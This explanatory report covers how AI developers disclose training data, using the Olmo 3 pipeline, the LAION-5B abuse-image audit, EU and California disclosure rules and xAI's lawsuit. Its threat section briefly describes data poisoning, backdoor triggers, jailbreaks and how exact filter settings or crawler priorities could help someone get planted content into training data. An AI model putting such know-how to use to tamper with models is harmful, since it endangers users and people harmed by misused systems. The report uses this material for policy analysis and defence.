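# Disclosing what an AI model was trained on without helping attackers

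## What training data documentation contains and who might misuse it

Training data documentation is the information an AI developer releases about the material its model learned from. It ranges from a paragraph on a company website to a complete copy of the text. Most of the argument about it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn by predicting the next fragment of text across trillions of words. That text affects what a model knows, which languages it handles well, whose writing it draws on and whose personal details it might repeat.

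Authors, patients, researchers and regulators all have reasons to ask what data a model was trained on. California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers to publish a summary of that data, as Shen, Liu and colleagues describe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). These details may also help someone expose a person in the data or tamper with a model, though some details help far more than others.

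### One article's route into a model

A hypothetical local newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, has 40,000 articles online. One of them, from 2016, reports a court case and names the defendant. Few developers publish enough to show whether a model was trained on such an article. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, the code and the intermediate versions of a family of language models.

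The first step is crawling, in which a program called a crawler visits web pages and saves copies of them. Most of the text in Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes such copies. The Olmo team took 104 of its collections, up to the end of 2024. Each monthly collection has an index. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes how the developers of a Turkish model used the indexes to locate Turkish pages and then downloaded only the parts of the archive files that contained them. Anyone could look for the Gazette's court report in the same way. When a developer runs its own crawler, there is no public index, and only the developer has the record. Ettinger and colleagues collected academic PDFs with their own crawler. They name it, AI2Bot, and state that it obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers are asked not to visit.

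Next, software extracts the article from the page and discards menus, headers and advertisements. The record of this step is little more than the name and version of a tool. The record of filtering is more detailed, because it consists of rules with numbers in them. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. They dropped pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too long, too short or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Other developers set the numbers differently. The pipeline in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), for a small model that runs on personal devices, keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words that a language classifier scores at least 0.65 for English. *CuraWeb* (2026), which documents a collection of web text, sets the minimum score at 0.5, so a Gazette column half in Irish might pass its language filter and fail the one in *MobileLLM-R2*.

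Some filters screen for personal information. The Olmo team used two language models to flag PDFs that linked private details to an individual, and then checked whether that type of document was meant for the public. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs, including bank statements, but kept conference papers. The court report would pass that test and stay in the data with the defendant's name.

The court report probably exists in several copies, since Common Crawl may have captured it many times and other sites may have reprinted it. Deduplication removes the extras. The Olmo pipeline first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. It then removed near-copies, keeping the most recent capture, and finally long passages that recurred across pages. That left 9.7 billion documents. The surviving copy of the court report might carry another site's address, so a list of addresses doesn't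 reliably show whose words are in the data. Developers also remove text that overlaps with the tests they will use to grade the model. For MobileLLM-R2, this removed 2.3 million documents.

A developer rarely trains on the remaining pool unchanged. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, trained many tiny models on different blends, and used the results to choose the proportions. They then repeated the best pages up to seven times. The final mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Web pages supply 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, with mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopedias making up the rest. The record of this stage consists of the shares and the number of times each document appears. The mix includes about 3.15 billion distinct web documents, roughly one for every eighty at the start,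 though many of the discarded documents were copies of ones that were kept. Finding the Gazette in Common Crawl therefore does not prove that a model trained on it.

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model is trained on the mix. It produces training logs and intermediate copies of the model. Olmo 3 was then trained in a shorter stage on 100 billion selected tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning generated by software such as another language model. Some synthetic text rewrites existing pages as questions and answers, and a search for an article's original sentences would miss a version rewritten this way.

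Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. They also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The records from this stage consist of prompts, answers and ratings, and anyone who reads them can see which subjects and languages the refusal examples covered.

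### Five levels of disclosure

A developer could release these records in more or less detail. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the recipient receives. Two of their levels are descriptions of the data, and three give access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example from the Harbour Gazette |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset description | Size, sources, kinds of content, processing steps | "News sites supplied 4% of the text. We removed duplicates." |
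| 1b. Supply-chain description | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, consent, vendors, workers | "We licensed the Gazette's archive through a broker in 2024." |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer about a given document | The editor submits the court report and the answer is yes |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or the instructions that generated it | A researcher receives 500 Gazette articles |
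| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages of training | A researcher can read every Gazette article in the form the model received |

Full access makes most of the other levels redundant, but not the supply-chain description. Someone with all 40,000 articles still could not tell from them whether the Gazette consented or what the developer paid. How sensitive a disclosure is also depends on how exact it is, not only on its level. For example, "we filter for language" and "we keep pages that score 0.65 or more" are both level 1a dataset descriptions, but only the second would help someone get a page past the filter.

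A "no" from a membership access service means only that one kind of search found nothing. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. Shen and colleagues call membership "an inherently fuzzy concept" and cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages even though the training data did not contain the matching word sequences.

Few developers take up the middle levels. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 came with no public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data or processing code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek V4 came with only weights. Olmo, the Swiss model Apertus and eleven others offered all three, although several held back part of the data. The survey found no notable model that combined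 closed weights with open data. Outsiders therefore have, at best, a written description of the data behind the most widely used systems.

### Four threats

Membership inference is an attempt to work out, from a model's behaviour or from published statistics, whether a particular person's record or a particular work was in the underlying data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the dataset reveals that a person has the disease.

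In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model until it reproduces text it has memorised. The attacker may want a work without paying for it, or private details about a person the text describes. NIST notes that membership inference can be a building block for extraction.

In a data poisoning attack, someone places material where a developer will collect it for training, to change how the resulting model behaves. One variety installs a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attack targets the model and, through it, the people who rely on it.

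A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Documentation might help attackers find jailbreaks by showing which languages or subjects have few safety examples. The target is again the model, but as Zingg and colleagues point out, the victims of a weapon built with the model's help may never have used it.

These threats also differ in timing. Membership inference and extraction target data that a developer has already used, so a record can remain exposed for as long as copies of the model exist. Jailbreak discovery targets the current model, and poisoning targets the next training run. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, so nothing that an attacker plants on the Gazette's site today can reach it. The published list of sources helps a poisoner only to predict what developers will collect next.

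Zingg and colleagues also count malicious insiders and malicious developers as adversaries. Documentation gives them little, since they can already see much or all of the data. It matters to outsiders, but not all of them are malicious. A novelist who tests whether a model was trained on their book is performing membership inference, and safety researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them.

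### Marginal risk

Almost any fact about a model could help somebody do harm, so the useful question is how much harm a disclosure adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed their test for models with public weights, and defined marginal risk as what such a model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. To apply the test, analysts identify the threat and the likely attacker, establish the existing risk and defences, and look for evidence that the release increases that risk. They then assess how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions.

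The same test applies to documentation. Suppose a developer announces that it used Common Crawl up to December 2024, which might help a hostile neighbour learn that the court report was in the data. The announcement adds little risk, because the report is on the Gazette's website and the neighbour can search Common Crawl's index and could often guess correctly that a large model used Common Crawl. Now suppose the developer offers membership access for posts from a private patients' forum, so that people can check whether a given post was in the data. No public source would supply that answer, and nobody can withdraw it once given, so the added risk could be serious.

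What a developer publishes with each release also adds to the information attackers already have, so a detail that is harmless on its own may pose a risk when combined with details published earlier.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Practice has improved slowly, and most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The test's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk is therefore a reason to stop worrying about a detail, but the reason to publish it has to be its value to the people who asked for it.

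### Three reasons for withholding

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for not describing the dataset. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, quotes this explanation in its *OpenAI* (2024) assessment and gives GPT-4 a zero on disclosure of data size. The assessment asked for the size to only one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". It is hard to see how so rough a number would help with any of the four attacks, though a competitor might well want it.

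Privacy protects the people the data describes. It is a strong reason to withhold the text of a medical record, but a weak reason to withhold how much of the training data is medical text. Security protects the model, its users and anyone a misused model could harm. It matters most for exact filter settings, future collection plans and gaps in safety training.

Commercial secrecy protects the developer. The proportions in a data mix can be valuable even if they contain no personal information, because finding good ones takes many trial models. NIST treats attempts to deduce these proportions from a model's behaviour as a separate kind of attack, called property inference. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General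 Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal court declined to suspend the law and found the trade-secret argument too abstract, according to the news site PPC Land. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision ten days later, Popular AI noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute argues that transparency laws should break up the companies' control over this information.

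Developers that keep training data secret for commercial reasons often also fear lawsuits, which would come from rights holders rather than competitors. Any rights holder can search open data for their own work, and Zingg and colleagues link that legal risk to a decline in the publication of training data. If the Harbour Gazette never licensed its archive, a developer that trained on it may have more to fear from the Gazette's editor than from a rival laboratory or a hacker. Developers can easily present this fear as concern for security, so it is important to ask whom each omission protects.

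## What outsiders need to know to hold a developer to account

A developer is accountable when someone outside the company can check a claim about its training data and act on what they find. A novelist who learns that a developer trained on their book can ask for payment or sue, but a statement that the data "includes books" gives them nothing to check and no obvious next step. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks who will read AI disclosures in general and which decisions they will inform. For training data, those decisions vary a good deal from reader to reader.

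### Six users and their questions

Shen and colleagues worked out the lowest level of disclosure that would serve each of the purposes people give for data transparency. They list purposes rather than people, and have no entry for a business or a safety regulator. The closest matches for those two are their entries on data quality and on representativeness. Arranged by who is asking, the results look like this:

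| Who asks | Question | Lowest level that answers it | Can an outsider check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright holder | Did you train on my work? | 2a. Membership access | Only with access to the data |
| Copyright holder | Did you have a licence? | 1b. Supply-chain description | Owners can complain, but a regulator cannot easily check every licence |
| Person | Does the data include personal information? | 1a. Dataset description | A regulator may need the data itself |
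| Person | Am I in it? | 2a. Membership access | The person can see whether the model reveals their details, but cannot rule out use |
| Business | Where did the data come from, and how did you clean it? | 1a and 1b | A regulator could inspect the processing code |
| Business | Does it represent my customers? | 2b. Subset access | Yes, if the sample is large and random |
| Researcher | Did you remove the test questions? | 1a. Dataset description | The model's behaviour may expose large omissions |
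| Researcher | Is this test question in the data? | 2a. Membership access | Partly, from how the model does on the test |
| Data worker | Do you state what you paid, and the working conditions? | 1b. Supply-chain description | Workers can, customers cannot |
| Safety regulator | What did you filter out? | 1a and 1b | By inspecting the processing code |
| Safety regulator | What is still there? | 2b or 2c. Full access | By examining the data |

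Membership access would serve the Harbour Gazette's editor well, but the defendant named in the 2016 court report would have a harder time searching. They may not know which pages mention them, so they would need to search by name, which is a looser kind of membership query. None of the rules that Shen and colleagues compared required either kind of membership access.

A firm that wants to build an advice service in Irish can learn from a dataset description how much Irish the data contains. To find out whether the data reflects its customers, it would need a large random sample. Even that sample could mislead the firm, because developers can give more weight to under-represented groups during training, so a model may serve a group well even if the data represents that group badly. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.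 The firm would often learn more by testing the model on its customers' questions.

Researchers look for test questions in the training data because a model trained on them can score well from memory. A developer's statement that it removed them helps, but to check a particular question, researchers need membership access, which lets them find out whether a specific text is in the training data.

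Data workers, who write and label training examples, already know what they were paid. Shen and colleagues cite reports of Kenyan workers who did traumatic labelling work without job security. A supply-chain description gives data workers a public statement they can contradict, and their complaints may be the main way anyone discovers that a description is false.

A safety regulator might want to know whether a developer removed illegal images or instructions for making weapons from the training data. The regulator can read a description of the filters to learn what the developer tried to remove, and can check the code to see whether the filters existed. But someone has to look at the data to find out what the filters missed.

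### Three gaps

According to Shen and colleagues, disclosure rules can fail in three ways. One is the specification gap, a mismatch between a rule's purpose and the information it requires. California, for example, requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material. Copyright begins as soon as someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so any large collection of web pages is full of protected work, and nearly every developer of a large model would have to answer yes. Google stated under the law that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright".

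The novelist can't learn from that answer whether their book was used, or the Gazette's editor whether the developer had a licence. It doesn't help a business choose between suppliers either, since they would all give the same answer. A "no" would be more useful, because it would identify a developer that had trained only on public-domain text. Geist's *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), a submission to a government consultation, calls instead for transparency about the works included in the data, which is much closer to what a copyright holder needs.

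Like lawmakers, people who create tools for documenting datasets tend to write questions without a particular reader in mind. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviewed 59 academic works on these tools and found that their creators tended to offer overly general tools based on their own needs.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone verifies. Advocates of data documentation often compare it to nutrition labels on food, but those labels have not always been accurate. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to figures that Shen and colleagues cite. Labels were much more accurate for other nutrients. Deseret News (1994) reported that in the FDA's analysis of 300 foods that year, about 87% of all values were accurate, including 94% of those for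 fat and 93% of those for calories. Some of the vitamin errors may have arisen because vitamin A is difficult to measure in a standard way. The labels were fairly reliable on what most shoppers look for and poor on vitamins, but shoppers could not have known this from reading them.

The FDA's checks on food labels were inadequate. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, warned that laboratories would test relatively few labels and that visual reviews could not verify the nutrient values. The FDA did no random sampling of labels after 1996, according to a later GAO statement quoted by Baking Business. In the 2007 fiscal year it inspected 96 of the tens of thousands of foreign food firms, and GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008) concluded that the agency had little assurance that companies were complying. Shen and colleagues report that the FDA won only two court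 injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

Outsiders can't check most statements about training data the way a rival or consumer group can check a food label, by buying the product and sending it to a laboratory. Nobody can learn by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, and it is hard to prove from the model alone that a developer used a particular document. Developers that fear lawsuits also have little reason to be exact, since the penalty for a vague answer may be far smaller than the cost of a lawsuit.

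Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the disclosure. US home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. A customer who objects to training on copyrighted journalism also has no alternative if every model that writes news well has learned from it. Companies can also adapt to the rule instead of improving. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be punished for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A developer could similarly declare that its data "may include" every sensitive category.

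Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who have the time and skill to interpret them. This works only if the disclosures give them enough detail.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known case of outsiders finding something serious in training data depended on full public access. LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions, and let anyone download it. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

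In 2023, a researcher who suspected from keywords in LAION-5B, a public dataset, that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM) tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied online abuse (Fortune, 2023). Thiel checked the dataset mainly by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files, with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes for known abuse images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). This method lets researchers identify a match without looking at the picture. He also used image classifiers and searches for similar images to find possible CSAM that wasn't on the lists.

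The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers reported the links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the images could be removed. LAION said it had applied "rigorous filters" before releasing the index, and it withdrew the dataset.

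Everyone who had downloaded LAION's index still had its links to child abuse images. The images were already on the web, but LAION had gathered links to them in a single file. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that it is hard to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) quotes Thiel as saying that a scrape of the entire internet "should have been confined to a research operation".

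LAION defended open release by arguing that it lets anyone inspect a dataset and help correct it. The audit largely supports this. A private dataset built from the same web pages could contain the same images, and no outsider would find them. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* describes how journalists and scholars study open datasets as imperfect substitutes for closed ones. As a result, the developers who publish their data get most of the scrutiny.

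The dataset returned in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, which LAION compared with hashes it had already computed for its images (LAION, 2024). LAION removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. These included the 1,008 from the audit, and LAION thinks most of the others were dead. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information.

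Deleting only the abuse links would have let anyone with both versions compare them and recover a list of exactly those links. LAION removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so a comparison does not single out the abuse links. Researchers must now state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading the data. LAION complained that it first heard of the findings from the press, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the index before the news drew attention to it.

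This audit did not need a public index to match known images. Child-protection organisations could have sent their hashes to LAION and received yes-or-no answers, which is membership access, and the clean-up worked almost exactly this way. However, the original tip came from someone browsing open data, and searching for unlisted images required access to the whole collection. The 1,008 validated links were about one in 5.8 million, so a random sample of a million links would probably have contained none. A regulator looking for rare but very harmful material therefore needs a way to search the full dataset, though the public may not need one.

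### The case for disclosing decisions instead

Some critics think a list of contents is the wrong thing to ask for. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset does little to explain why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Developers build datasets through improvised and repeated decisions, but the documentation later presents these as a tidy sequence, which hides the points at which someone could have chosen differently.

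Orr's main example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers discover new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. The Gazette might be missing from a dataset because of a rule like this, and a list of the dataset's contents would not reveal the rule. For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators about how they work.

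The best reply is the case of LAION-5B. LAION had published its filtering methods before the audit, so its standards were already public, but only an inspection of the contents showed that the filters had missed something. Orr's own point about tidy documentation also applies to reasons. A company can describe its motives as neatly as its sources, and outsiders would find the motives harder to check.

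The reply is incomplete, though, because the audit did not explain why the filters had failed, which anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know. The novelist and the researcher with a list of test questions need to know only what is in the data, but someone who wants a developer to change how it collects data also needs to know about the developer's decisions. Some of those decisions are more sensitive than the contents. A crawler's exact priorities would help someone trying to poison the data far more than a general explanation of why it favours certain sources.

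### How much developers disclosed in 2025

Few of the largest developers provide either kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twenty concern training data: twelve on how the company acquired it, three on processing, and five on properties such as size and languages. These are among 34 "upstream" indicators, which also cover computing power, energy and cost.

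The average upstream score was 9.2 out of 34, and the median was 6. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, so they satisfied none of the twenty data indicators. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each scored at most 3, so none of them can have satisfied more than three. At least one company scored 34. The only upstream indicator that a large majority of companies satisfied was naming the company that supplies their computing power. No company adequately measured and disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports, which a separate indicator covers.

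The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of that fall is probably due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025, before California's law took effect.

The index is lenient in some respects. It requires only the five largest sources of each type of data, and a company generally gets the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. Most of the data indicators require descriptions, at levels 1a and 1b. One covers whether any third party has direct access to the data, but none covers whether a person can find out if a particular document is in it. A developer could satisfy all twenty and still be unable to tell the novelist, or the defendant in the Gazette's court report, whether it had used the text they asked about.

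## What current rules make public

The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to complete a form, while California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics and lets developers cover them in their own words. A developer could comply with both laws without telling the Harbour Gazette's editor whether its model was trained on the 2016 court report.

### The European form

The form is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers of open models must complete it too, and their answers must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", so most of the fields are broad.

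A developer identifies itself and its model. A company that has modified someone else's model names the original and describes only the data it added. For each type of data, the developer ticks one of three size bands. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The bands divide at 1 million and 1 billion for images, and at 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The top of the middle text band is ten thousand times the bottom, so a tiny model with 2 billion tokens would fall into the same band as Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion.

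The developer also describes the kinds of content, such as press articles or computer code, and gives the month it last collected data. It describes the languages, especially the EU's official ones, but does not have to state how much text it has in each, so the firm that wants to build an advice service in Irish could learn that the data includes Irish, but not whether it includes a thousand pages or a hundred million.

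The form requires more detail about public datasets, which are collections compiled by a third party that anyone can download for free. Developers must name and link to every "large" one they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type in the training set, measured after filtering. For example, a developer with 2 trillion tokens of public text would have to name any dataset that supplied more than 60 billion. At most 33 datasets of each type can pass that threshold, and the rest need only a general description. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that got the Gazette's articles from it would name Common Crawl and not the Gazette.

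Developers have to disclose much less about private datasets. A developer that has licensed data from rights holders or their representatives has to state only that such licences exist and what types of data they cover. For the Gazette's archive, the public would see two ticked boxes, "yes" and "text". The European Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the contracts they have signed. The Gazette's owner would know, but a freelance reporter whose articles the owner licensed would not. For private data from other third parties, such as data brokers, developers name the main datasets only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

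Developers that crawled the web themselves, or hired someone to do it, must name the crawlers and explain how they behave, including whether they respect robots.txt and paywalls. They must also give the months in which collection started and ended, describe the kinds of websites involved, and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domain names, whichever is lower.

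On the form, the developer must also say whether it trained on people's conversations with its models and whether it used data from its other services, such as email or social media. It must describe those services but not the data they supplied. For synthetic data, it names any models on the market that generated the text and gives some information about unreleased ones. An honest answer would show whether the developer had trained on a rival's output. A final category covers everything else, including scanned documents and examples that people wrote or labelled for the developer.

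The last fields cover data processing. Developers explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. They don't have to state the filters' settings or how much content was removed, and they can leave out any filtering meant to make the model more capable. LAION could have truthfully completed the field on illegal content before the 2023 audit, since it did apply filters.

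The most important omission is how much of the data came from each source. Under the notice, developers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". A reader could learn that a model was trained on web pages, academic papers and code, but not what share each supplied. Olmo 3's developers did report this, with web pages supplying 76.1% of the text. The form also does not require developers to list individual works, the number of times each document appeared in training, or what they paid for data and labelling. Developers can add any of this voluntarily.

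### A crawl of five million sites

Suppose a large developer's crawler collects pages from 5 million domains. The developer must list the 500,000 that supplied the most content and can omit the other 4.5 million. A small firm that ran the same crawl would have to list only 1,000 domains, because 5% would be 250,000, which is over the 1,000-domain limit.

Either list would leave out most of the sites but a smaller share of the text, because large sites supply much of it. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that in FineWeb, a public collection of web text from 4 million domains, the largest 1,000 domains held 13% of the pages and the largest 10,000 held 28%. If pages were spread about as unevenly across the 5 million domains, the small firm's list would cover roughly an eighth of them. The large developer's list would be fifty times as long as FineWeb's top 10,000, so it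 should cover far more than a quarter.

With 40,000 articles, the Gazette would have a good chance of appearing on the large developer's list but very little chance of appearing on the small firm's. A novelist's website with a dozen pages would be on neither. Sites in Irish would also rank low, since the form ranks domains by size regardless of language. Thousands of blogs on one hosting platform could appear as a single name, because the form requires only the main part of each address.

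Even a listed site's owner would learn little about any one page. Developers don't have to state how much data they took from each site, so the Gazette's editor could not tell whether the developer had used three articles or all 40,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders who ask about unlisted sites.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 that are available to the public in California, including free ones. It has no exception for small companies or open models, as Popular AI notes. The bill defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so the law covers more than pretraining data (AGORA's copy of the bill, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*,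 2024).

| What California requires | Closest field in the European form |
|---|---|
| 1. The sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, descriptions of most others |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | None |
| 3. The number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Three size bands for each type of data |
| 4. The types of data points | Types of content |
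| 5. Whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or is all in the public domain | Part of the description of some datasets |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Yes-or-no questions about licences and other private data |
| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Questions about user data, and part of the description of some datasets |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
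| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data | Opt-outs and illegal content only |
| 10. When the data was collected | Months of crawling and the latest month of collection |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same question, plus the models that generated it |

Unlike the European form, California's law does not require developers to disclose a list of websites, crawler names or languages. Neither requires them to disclose the mix of training data.

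The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in US airspace, and systems for national security or defence that only federal agencies can use.

Nobody has settled how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, California's legislators adopted the phrase in place of a requirement to describe each dataset. The firm sees this as recognition that a developer's selection of data might be proprietary. But it also argues that a single summary of all the datasets may defeat the law's purpose, because a company could name several sources without saying which one supplied or owned each dataset.

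### What developers have published

A closed laboratory's summary can be very short. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and may include copyrighted works and personal information. OpenAI states that it processes the data using "a variety of techniques".

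According to the summary, OpenAI trains on some user data and users can opt out. This information is useful to anyone deciding whether to paste a private document into ChatGPT. The summary also states that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The later date is puzzling because the company released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020. It may refer only to systems that the law covers, but OpenAI does not explain.

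Anthropic's Californian disclosure goes through the topics one at a time and gives more context, according to a comparison of the two by the law firm Goodwin (2026). Neither company names a specific dataset. Goodwin expects other developers to base their own disclosures on these, so the first vague summaries may set the standard for later ones.

The European form requires names, so it should produce more, but developers have not supplied all of them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found that no developer had identified the websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary, for example, contained nothing about the domains it had scraped, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Mistral, a French developer, did not name its crawlers, and a site's owner needs a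 crawler's name to block it through robots.txt.

These findings mean that the Gazette's editor in the worked example above currently has no list of 500,000 domains to search, although the rule requires one.

Open developers fill in the same form. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) completed one for Apertus 1.5. Its opening fields give a version number, the date of the last update (July 17, 2026) and an email address for questions. Readers of this form are in a much better position than readers of OpenAI's summary, mainly because Apertus's data and processing code are public, so outsiders can check much of the form against them. The form can still leave out a lot of detail. For example, a summary for Olmo 3 would have to name Common Crawl, but not the 24 topics, the 20 quality grades or the exact proportions.

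Even finding the forms takes some effort, because there is no central register and each developer publishes its form separately, in its own format. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act* collects them in one dataset so readers can compare the answers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

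The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Members of the public can also submit complaints to the AI Office, and whistleblowers can use a confidential channel, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

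The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work. It would therefore struggle to discover that a developer had left out one source it didn't want to disclose. A missing list of websites is much easier to catch, because anyone who opens the summary can see that the list isn't there.

The European Commission reserved the right to revise the form before enforcement began. Its download page still has the July 2025 version, so the bands and thresholds have not changed.

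AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it under a general law against unfair competition. By January 2026, the state's attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance.

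### xAI's trade-secret argument

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) contains the fullest case that a developer has made for keeping these details secret. Its main argument has five premises:

1. Trade secrets are property, and the US Constitution forbids the government to take property without compensation.
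2. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.
3. The sources of xAI's data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them meet both conditions.
4. AB 2013 forces xAI to publish those details.
5. Publication destroys a trade secret, and California offers no compensation.

If all five are true, the law takes xAI's property unconstitutionally. The general legal points are fairly secure, since the US Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. xAI describes serious efforts to maintain secrecy, including confidentiality agreements and access to datasets that expires when a project ends. The dispute is mostly about whether the details are valuable and whether the law requires xAI to disclose them.

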